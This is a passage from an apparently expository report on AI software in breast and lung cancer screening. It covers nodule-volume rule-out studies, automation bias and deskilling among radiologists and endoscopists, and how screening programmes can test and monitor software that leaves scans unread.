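As in the mammography simulations, leaving scans unread prevents false alarms but can also miss cancers. At the usual cancer rates in lung screening, a group of 366 would include fewer than ten cancers, far too few to compare how many each arrangement would miss.

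### Ruling out scans by nodule volume

In lung screening, the decision to leave a scan unread can depend on nodule volume. The software finds each nodule, traces its edge and calculates its volume. The scan counts as negative if no nodule has a solid part of 100 cubic millimetres or more, which is the volume of a sphere about 5.8 millimetres across.

An auditor can check a decision based on a nodule's measurement and a threshold more easily than a mammogram's risk score. If a cancer turns up later in a cleared scan, the auditor can look at the outline the software drew, measure the nodule again and determine whether the measurement or the threshold was wrong. But this works only for nodules the software found. A neural network usually finds the nodules, and if it misses one, nobody will know until someone looks at the scan.

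Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, tested the rule on the first scans of 1,252 people from a British screening trial. Doctors had found 31 lung cancers in that round. The software detected all 31 but measured one at less than 100 cubic millimetres, so the rule would have left that scan unread.

The researchers conclude that the approach does not lead to missed cancers, because the software detected the nodule. The participant would still have received a negative result. A radiologist applying the same threshold might have given the same result, or she might have noticed a suspicious shape and ignored the threshold.

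The NPV was 99.8%, in a group where 97.5% of people had no cancer to begin with.

Lancaster and colleagues also compared the software with a panel of European experts, who judged 815 of the scans negative and said the other 437 needed follow-up. The software made fewer errors than the human readers. The panel agreed with 92.0% of the software's negative results.

The estimated saving in reading was at most 79%, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. If the software had cleared 79% of the scans and the panel had agreed on 92.0% of them, the panel would have called about 910 scans negative, not 815. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, gives a more plausible figure. The software found nodules at or above the threshold in 34% of participants, which would leave about 66% of scans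 unread. The panel would have wanted follow-up for roughly 65 of the people whose scans would go unread.

Jiang and colleagues examined a weakness of relying on nodule size alone. Perifissural nodules lie against the folds that divide the lungs into lobes. Radiologists recognise typical ones by their shape and position and know they are harmless, but the software could only measure them, so it would send any above the size threshold to a radiologist. This mattered little, as only 24 participants (1.9%) had a typical perifissural nodule as their only finding above the threshold. None of the 57 typical perifissural nodules in the study was cancer.

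### Six missed cancers in BioMILD

*Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Balbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 4,104 first scans from BioMILD, an Italian screening trial. The researchers ran software on the scans and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years. This test sorted scans by Lung-RADS category, and those in categories 1 and 2 would go unread. The numbers of scans called positive in the table were calculated from the published rates.

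| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Specificity | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Cancers called negative, out of 68 | 6 | 7 |
| Scans called positive | about 1,040 | about 465 |
| Share of positive scans with cancer | 6.0% | 13.1% |

The software would have cleared 74.7% of the scans. Its low specificity would be a serious problem if each positive scan led to a follow-up, because more than twice as many people would be called back. Low specificity matters less in autonomous triage, since a radiologist reads the positive scans and can dismiss the false alarms, but this takes reading time that a more specific product would have saved.

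The two sensitivities in the table are not enough to calculate the sensitivity of the combination. If radiologists read only the scans that the AI flagged, and read them as they had originally, the programme would miss the six cancers in the cleared scans, plus any cancers in the flagged scans that the radiologists had originally missed. The total would be seven if the radiologists' original seven misses included all six, and 13 if they included none, which would lower sensitivity to 81%. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on how many of the six cancers the radiologists had caught, which is the distinction between gross and net misses.

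In BioMILD, the software missed one cancer in about every 510 scans it cleared. Radiologists in AITIC found one cancer in about every 1,800 mammograms the AI had cleared, but that count includes only net misses, whereas the six in BioMILD are gross misses. Lung cancer is also more common among people screened for it than breast cancer is among people screened for that, so equally accurate software would miss more cancers per thousand unread scans.

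### Changing the rule changes the errors

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested another product on the first scans of 990 Swedish women. The product missed a relevant nodule in 23 women and gave six others too low a risk category. These 29 women were 14% of those who needed follow-up under the study's rules. None of the errors involved cancers that doctors had treated by the end of the study.

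Under the European criteria of 2025, all 29 women counted as negative, so the software's errors became correct results even though its output had not changed. A programme must therefore settle its nodule rule before it adopts software for rule-out, and evidence gathered under one rule may not hold under another. England, for example, follows up solid nodules from 80 cubic millimetres. If it used a 100-cubic-millimetre rule without first raising that threshold, it would overlook people it now monitors.

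The share of scans that radiologists could leave unread also varies with the product and the rule. With the Stockholm software, it was 49%. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, the AI called 35% of scans positive and would have left the other 65% unread, while expert radiologists called only 19% positive. The AI would have cleared 11 of the 147 scans that the experts called positive.

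A rule for first scans must be changed for later rounds. NHS England requires follow-up of a nodule that is new since the last scan if it measures at least 30 cubic millimetres, because it has grown to that size within a known time. In these rounds, the software must match each nodule with the earlier scan and measure its growth.

*AI performance for nodule volume doubling time* tested software that measures nodule growth on 939 follow-up scans from the British trial. The software looked for nodules of at least 100 cubic millimetres that were doubling in volume within 400 days. At three months, the expert panel found such growth in 11 cases. The software missed one, and individual readers missed between two and seven. The result is encouraging for measurement, a task that suits software, but it is based on very few cases.

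All these comparisons used scans that people had also read, and the British and Italian studies were retrospective. The comparisons have the same limits as the early mammography simulations. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* also compared the software's negative results with readings by radiologists and an expert panel, using another 3,678 first scans from a European trial. None of these published studies is a lung screening counterpart to AITIC.

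The number of scans cleared also overstates the time saved, because normal scans are the quickest to read. The German ministry allows five minutes for a first reading and another 15 minutes of radiologists' time when a scan needs a second reader and a joint decision. If 70 of 100 scans are normal and the other 30 need a second reader, the total is 950 minutes, of which the normal scans take 350. Software that cleared all 70 normal scans would therefore save only 37% of the radiologists' time.

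### What else an unread CT would have shown

A low-dose CT shows the heart, the large blood vessels and part of the upper abdomen as well as the lungs. England's report form has fields for emphysema (lung damage, usually from smoking), scarring of the lungs, active tuberculosis, calcium in the arteries of the heart, swelling of the aorta and masses in the centre of the chest. Radiologists call these incidental findings because the scan was not done to find them.

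Some incidental findings need urgent treatment. NHS England's protocol calls for direct hospital admission if a finding may be life-threatening, and urgent referral for a badly widened aorta or signs of cancer elsewhere. Severe calcium in the heart's arteries may lead a GP to assess the person's risk of heart disease. A scan with no large nodule can show any of these, so a rule based only on nodule volume would miss them.

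Leaving scans unread could miss many incidental findings. Under the English standards, referrals for suspected lung cancer should stay below 7% of people screened, and referrals for significant incidental findings below 8%. If software left 70,000 of 100,000 scans unread, and only 2% of those contained an incidental finding that needed referral, the programme would miss 1,400 such findings. That is about ten times the number of cancers left in the unread scans at BioMILD's rate.

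Missing some findings would not harm the participant. Minor incidental findings are common. NHS England warns that they can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests, and it tells radiologists not to pass on findings that have no clinical importance. Leaving scans unread would prevent some of this harm, but radiologists would miss dangerous findings as well as trivial ones.

One remedy is to have software look for the other conditions too. NHS England notes that commercial screening software already reports some findings besides nodules, and that radiologists must add those it leaves out. For autonomous triage, the software would have to detect every condition that the programme wanted radiologists to review, and researchers would have to test it on each. Every added condition would also send more scans to radiologists. Calcium in the heart's arteries is common among older smokers, so requiring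 radiologists to read every scan that shows it could cancel much of the reduction in their workload.

A trained radiographer could instead check the cleared scans for other conditions. This would still save radiologists' time, but it would no longer be autonomous triage because a person would read every scan. A programme could also decide to look only for lung cancer and tell participants so. Clinicians in England currently tell people before the scan that the programme will inform them and arrange care if it finds another condition that needs action, so they would have to change what they say.

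### Chest X-rays

More software products are available for chest X-rays, but better evidence is scarce here too. In LungIMPACT, a British trial with more than 93,000 chest X-rays, using AI to prioritise X-rays did not get people to a CT scan or a diagnosis sooner. Changing the order in which radiologists read X-rays will make little difference if people mainly wait for a CT appointment or a clinic.

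In September 2023, NICE concluded that AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer needed more research, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays* reports. NICE listed 14 products, including ChestLink, which Oxipit designed to report some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The conclusion concerns X-rays of people referred by GPs, so it does not apply directly to screening.

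Japan screens with chest X-rays, and two people read each one. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested whether AI could replace the first of them. The researchers selected 1,847 examinations, out of 320,329, that the two readers had marked as suspected lung cancer. Three AI models detected between 62.5% and 77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the first readers, and all three were noninferior.

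Because the human pair had already flagged all these images, the comparison leaves out any cancer that both people missed. A human would still read every X-ray in this design, so the comparison provides no direct evidence for leaving any of them unread.

### Why breast results do not simply carry over

The evidence for both uses of AI is much stronger in breast screening than in lung screening, but the two kinds of programme differ in ways that affect what each use can achieve.

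| | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 people or examinations | about 6 | 11 in HANSE, 17 in BioMILD, 25 in the British trial |
| Human readers | usually two in Europe | one in England; one or two in Germany |
| Time per reading | 25 seconds in Norway | about 3 minutes in Seoul; 5 minutes in the German estimate |
| Randomised evidence on decision support | MASAI, 105,915 women | the Seoul trial, 911 people and no cancers |
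| Evidence on autonomous triage | AITIC, a prospective study of 31,301 women | comparisons on a few thousand stored scans |

Leaving a CT unread saves far more time than leaving a mammogram unread. At five minutes per scan, leaving 66,000 of 100,000 CTs unread would save 5,500 hours. Having two radiologists read all 100,000 mammograms, at 25 seconds per reading, takes only about 1,400 hours. The English programme asks radiologists to report 12 to 20 scans in each clinical session, normally four hours, or 12 to 20 minutes per scan including the report. The incentive to adopt rule-out is therefore stronger in lung screening, especially where chest radiologists are few. According to EMJ's *NHS Lung Cancer Screening Scales Imaging Nationwide*, a network of 180 specialists reads the scans for England's programme.

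The number of people who read each scan limits how a screening programme can use AI. A European breast programme can cut its workload by dropping the second reader for low-risk women, as the MASAI trial did, and a radiologist still sees every mammogram. England's lung programme has only one reader per scan, so removing that reading would mean that no one looks at the scan. NICE notes that the health service uses AI only alongside professionals, who make the final decision on each report.

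A trial planned in Taiwan, Taipei Veterans General Hospital's *Evaluation of AI-assisted LDCT Screening in Lung Cancer*, may narrow the gap in evidence on decision support. Researchers plan to assign people at several centres to AI-assisted or conventional reading and compare accuracy, cancer diagnoses and deaths. Radiologists in Seoul doubled their follow-up recommendations but found no cancers as a result, so a trial that counts cancers and deaths could establish whether the extra scans benefit patients. The trial had not begun enrolling participants when the hospital registered it.

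## Do radiologists catch the AI's mistakes?

Decision support relies on the assumption that a radiologist who sees the AI's output will correct it when it is wrong. She can find a cancer in two ways, by accepting a correct mark or by noticing a tumour that the AI left unmarked. The sensitivity of the pair is therefore:

P(AI marks the cancer) × P(reader accepts the mark) + P(AI leaves it unmarked) × P(reader finds it anyway)

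Suppose the AI marks 85% of cancers, and the radiologist accepts 95% of those marks and finds 60% of the cancers the AI misses. Together they detect 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60, or about 90%. If she becomes complacent and finds only 30% of the cancers the AI misses, the total falls to about 85%. If 600 of every 100,000 women screened have cancer, that drop means 27 more missed cancers per 100,000 women.

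The 60% is close to the figure in Bernstein and colleagues' data, where radiologists found 61% of low-scoring cancers. Those radiologists found 83% of all cancers, and the complacent reader in the example finds a slightly higher share, so a reader can be quite complacent and still get good overall results.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40,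 12 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

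These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study has no unaided result for comparison, and correct suggestions may have helped them reach the scores of about 80%. The study also counted any wrong rating as an error, although some neighbouring BI-RADS ratings lead to the same decision about recall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the comparison strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice.

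Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan took real AI ratings and changed 30% of them by one category, so the errors were plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, although each group had only two radiologists.

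### False alarms and unmarked cancers

An AI system can mislead a radiologist by marking something harmless or by leaving a cancer unmarked. Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against missed cancers. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in nine readers looking for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

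Even experienced readers have trouble with cancers that the AI doesn't mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with software from Lunit. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of mammograms that the software got wrong.

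| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 healthy scans the AI wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |
| Eye fixations per second on the missed cancers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation on the wrongly marked scans | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

When readers used the AI, they found little more than half as many of the cancers it had missed as they did without it. But they were also more accurate with it on the healthy scans where it had raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which the software had put three marks, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, and only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them that the findings were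 harmless.

The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. A 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and then decided against recall because the AI had not marked it.

An earlier Swedish study supports that explanation. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion, did a full double reading with consensus discussions. Six weeks later they repeated it with Lunit's software, using a threshold that matched the specificity of ordinary screening.

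| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' results moved closer to the software's. Individual readers changed a suspicious reading to normal 168 times and a normal reading to suspicious only six times. About a third of the changes to normal were wrong. After the consensus discussions, reading with AI had missed 39 cancers that were found without it, and had found 16 others. The radiologists had judged those 39 cancers suspicious six weeks earlier, so they could evidently notice them.

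Radiologists were more likely to defer to the AI on subtle signs, such as a distortion in the breast tissue, than on clear ones, such as tiny calcium deposits. They also missed more small invasive cancers than large ones, which is a particular concern in screening.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time looking at the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI marks the tumour, but a tumour the AI misses will be in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

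### Do doctors lose skill?

Regular use of AI might also make doctors worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark them on the live video. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

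*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctors used AI, so they still did some without it.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
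| Three months after AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have examined each bowel less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took.

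Detection with AI in the second period was also lower than unaided detection in the first. A change in patients or working conditions could explain both falls, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated trend in the doctors' skills probably does not explain the result, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. But the same argument also makes it hard to believe that AI eroded their skills so quickly. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI, which would still harm patients but would be easier to reverse.

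In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors reallocate their skills. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and can concentrate on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

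*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, found no such decline. They followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without. Unaided detection held steady, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved.

However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors using it, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, this would be a failure of attention while the AI is in use, as in the mammography experiments, rather than a loss of skill.

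Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the control groups had got worse at working without it. An American study avoids this problem by comparing 42 veterans' hospitals and clinics that received the software with 97 that did not. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The benefit therefore seems real, but the study doesn't show how well doctors at the AI sites would now do without the software.

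There is less evidence in radiology. The reader studies described above compare the same people with and without AI a few weeks apart, so they measure its immediate influence, not the effect of years of use. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues asked eight trainee radiologists to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on demand and with AI built into their usual system. This comparison is useful for deciding how to train people with AI, but it does not test for lasting skill loss. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish hospital study, concludes that research is still needed on whether radiologists lose skills, and to what extent.

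### How triage changes the remaining work

Autonomous triage also changes the mix of scans that radiologists read. In the invented programme described earlier, with 600 cancers per 100,000 women, a radiologist who reads 100 scans per session would see about three cancers in five sessions. If software cleared 60% of the scans and she still read 100 per session, she would see about seven.

People miss rare things more often than common ones when searching, so triage could raise both detection and recalls. Both effects were extreme in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where half of the scans had cancer. Radiologists without AI had much higher sensitivity than in the original screening, but they recalled a third of the healthy women instead of 2%. Some of those false alarms probably had other causes, since the radiologists couldn't see earlier mammograms and their decisions wouldn't lead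 to real recalls.

Triage changes the mix of scans much less. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, as saying that clearing half of the scans in a North American programme would raise the share of remaining scans with cancer from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He wonders whether radiologists would behave as if it had risen much further. The rises in detection and recalls in AITIC fit such a change in behaviour, although the radiologists there also had the AI's support.

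The reverse happens when software sorts the scans but a radiologist still reads all of them. In the invented programme, the 60,000 low-risk scans contain 18 cancers. A radiologist who read only those scans, 100 at a time, would meet one cancer in about 33 sessions. She would probably miss a larger share of the cancers than on an ordinary list, and a reassuring score could make this worse. Case-level oversight is therefore likely to be weakest on the scans that autonomous triage would leave unread. It still has some value, since the German radiologists in PRAIM found 20 cancers among the scans tagged as normal.

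Triage also gives radiologists less practice. If it cut their reading by 64%, as in AITIC, someone who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 1,800, and few of those would be obviously normal. Trainees would see fewer examples of how much healthy breasts vary. Nobody knows how much this would harm radiologists' judgement, but it would matter most if a fault forced the programme to return to full reading. Cancers would then make up a smaller share of a much longer list, and radiologists would have to find them after months or years away from that kind of work.

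### Countermeasures

The simplest proposal is for the radiologist to read the scan before she sees the AI's output. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says this takes the fewest resources of any available protection, and Germany's lung screening rules require it. His experiment suggests the protection is small. Radiologists who had first reached a correct reading alone still changed it to match wrong advice in 34% of cases, almost the same as the 36% rate of following wrong advice shown at the start.

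If the radiologist reads the images before seeing the AI's marks, her first judgement is on record, so a programme can see when the AI changed her mind. A programme could also forbid her to drop a suspicion just because the AI had marked nothing. In the Swedish study, that rule would have caught the cancers that readers dismissed, but it would have restored twice as many false alarms as cancers. In ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer, the rule would restore many more false alarms for each cancer caught.

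Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, had a larger measured effect. In Pesapane's experiment, they cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36% to 18% when the advice came first, and from 34% to 17% when it came second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because every radiologist used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

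Hiding low scores might prevent false reassurance. MASAI hid scores of 1 to 7, but its results can't isolate the effect of doing so. A reader who knows that the software marks anything suspicious can still infer from a lack of marks that it found nothing. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the software hid marks that scored below 10 out of 100, and readers still missed many of the unmarked cancers.

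A lower display threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add more false marks. AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues want software makers to put more weight on avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but without increasing the number of marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on scans with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on scans with none. Reducing missed cancers without adding marks would take more accurate software, because the two aims conflict for any given product.

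The newest proposal is to show radiologists how reliable each AI prediction is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 meeting. The system sorts predictions into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain results, for which it advises radiologists to use their own judgement.

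| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| NPV | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The gain in sensitivity is very large, and specificity did not differ significantly. However, an NPV of 66.4% means that about a third of the scans that unaided readers called normal contained cancer, so the test set had a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. Bahl says the system needs testing in larger reader studies and in varied screening populations.

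Overall sensitivity also doesn't show what radiologists did when the system was confident and wrong. In the Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues, the one cancer that double reading found and their strategy missed was among the exams the system was confident about. A label that says a negative result is reliable could make a radiologist even less likely to question such a mistake.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. Neither has yet been shown to reduce automation bias, but the audits would at least show whether doctors' unaided skill was declining.

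### How the trials could still go well

Radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM found more cancers with AI support, even though the experiments suggest that radiologists often fail to correct the AI's mistakes. The formula helps explain how both can be true. The harm from complacency depends on how many cancers the AI leaves unmarked, and researchers who study automation bias deliberately choose scans on which the AI is wrong. In the test set that Taib and colleagues used, the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that the AI missed 15 of 171 diagnosed cancers, or 9%, in ordinary American practice.

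The table applies both figures to the example at the start of this section, with the reader still accepting 95% of correct marks.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Pair's sensitivity if the reader finds 60% of those | Pair's sensitivity if she finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 83% | 72% |
| 15% | 90% | 85% |
| 9% | 92% | 89% |

The same complacency lowers radiologists' performance by almost 11 percentage points in a test set with many AI errors, but by less than 3 in ordinary practice. The AI's correct marks on cancers that a radiologist would have overlooked can easily outweigh the smaller loss.

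The experiments also differ from practice in that readers know their decisions won't harm any woman, and the British readers had little experience with AI. More experience could teach radiologists where the software tends to fail, or make them trust it more. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), worries that radiologists used to an accurate system might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

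Results in practice also depend on who reads the scans. The American study with one reader per scan found no significant change in screening outcomes after AI was introduced. Another study, described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), found that an AI workflow helped general radiologists but made no significant difference for breast specialists, who presumably miss fewer of the cancers that AI can flag.

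In AITIC, radiologists reading with AI support found 54 cancers that were missed without it, but missed 13 that were found without it. Some of the 13 reflect ordinary disagreement between readers, and others may be cancers that the AI left unmarked and the radiologists then missed. Finding all 13 would have raised the detection rate from 7.3 to 7.7 per 1,000 women.

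## How can a programme supervise scans that no one reads?

A radiologist who opens a mammogram looks for cancer and also checks the quality of the image. Staff must then make sure that each result goes to the right woman. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that eight of the nine British services they interviewed still ran this process on paper, partly to guard against sending out wrong results. If no one opens a scan, the programme needs other ways to do these jobs.

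With no reader to check each scan, the programme must rely mainly on system-level oversight. This requires checks before launch, checks on every scan, and checks that take years to produce results.

### Testing before launch

Results from elsewhere are a weak guide to how software will perform locally. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but the likely range in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. Retinal screening has the same problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test in India of several products that detect diabetic eye disease, in which sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98%.

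A common test would at least make products comparable. Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) propose one for Germany in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* (requirements for the quality assurance of AI models for early detection of lung cancer). They argue that a CE mark can't replace it, because manufacturers choose their own test data and assessors check only the performance the manufacturer claims.

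The proposed test would use two kinds of scan. Real screening scans, from several sites and types of scanner, would show whether the software finds cancers. Hahn and colleagues want biopsy or follow-up to confirm the outcomes, since radiologists disagree about which nodules need attention. They would test the software's measurements on phantoms, which are physical test objects or simulated nodules inserted into real scans. A phantom's volume is known, unlike the exact volume of a nodule in a living person.

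The test cases would stay secret so that manufacturers could not tune their software to them. A manufacturer would submit its software in a sealed package, and the testing body would run it on its own computers and release only summary results. For each test, the testing body would draw cases at random from a larger collection and limit how often any case could be used. It would repeat the test after software updates and add new scans to the collection as scanners changed.

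In this test the software works without a radiologist. For decision support, the test is mainly a way to compare products, and Hahn and colleagues suggest a later stage that includes a radiologist. For autonomous triage, the test is close to how the software would be used. But a central test can't show how the software handles images from a particular site's scanner, so a local test is still necessary.

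In AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*, Kicky van Leeuwen, who works on a public register of health AI products, notes that every German lung centre must now choose a product, with limited guidance on how to validate it locally or check it afterwards. Researchers elsewhere have begun to build suitable collections of scans. *LUCQUE* (2026) describes one from Québec's screening programme.

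### A silent run

In a silent run, the software scores current patients' scans but nobody acts on the scores. Kelly and colleagues did this with Google's mammography software at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. They had set the software's recall thresholds using scans from about 2016.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader's recall rate, early weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
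| AI's recall rate, early weeks | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader's recall rate, after the threshold was reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI's recall rate, after the threshold was reset | 6.7% | 10% |

The software still ranked scans as accurately as it had ranked the older ones, so the threshold was the main problem. The researchers reset it after about two weeks. They had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, but one of the two services still missed that target.

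A silent run can expose a badly set threshold within weeks, but measuring missed cancers takes much longer. The London run covered 9,266 women, and screening found cancers in 73 of them. Even if the software had been clearing scans and none of those 73 had fallen below its threshold, the true share of cancers below it could have been as high as 4%. In the invented programme described earlier, with 60,000 unread scans, that would mean 24 missed cancers instead of 18.

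A longer run gives a better estimate. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes how South Birmingham's breast screening service ran AI silently beside its human readers for eight months and reviewed the cases on which they disagreed. A programme that plans to leave scans unread has a particular reason not to rush this stage, because it is the last time radiologists will read every scan and so the last easy chance to count the cancers they would find below the threshold.

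### Which scans must go back to a human?

Software can't assess every scan. Kelly and colleagues excluded women with breast implants and examinations with missing or extra images, and they note that a programme using AI as a second reader would still need a human to read these. In autonomous triage, the safe rule is to send a radiologist any scan the software has not fully processed.

One of their exclusions would be harder to apply without a reader, because the software skipped scans that the first radiologist had marked as needing a repeat for technical reasons. A radiographer could instead check each image when she takes it, or other software could. For lung scans, *Low-Dose CT Quality Assurance at Scale* describes automated checks for excessive noise and for scans that cover too much or too little of the body.

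Automated quality checks can fail too, especially with unfamiliar equipment. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software on photographs of the retina that field workers in India took with handheld cameras. The software had been developed on hospital photographs, and it recognised only 65% of the field images that were too poor to grade. If it had been clearing patients on its own, some could have received a normal result based on an unusable image.

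### How the scores drift

AI software that was safe at launch can become less safe without any change to its code. Its scores depend on the images, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and its image-processing software. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports settings from 498 British mammography systems. There were seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose setting ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. One screening centre had custom image processing.

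Mackenzie and colleagues describe an earlier study in which mammography machines received a software upgrade. The upgrade changed image sharpness so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but the AI began to recall several times as many women. Resetting the AI's threshold brought the recall rate back down.

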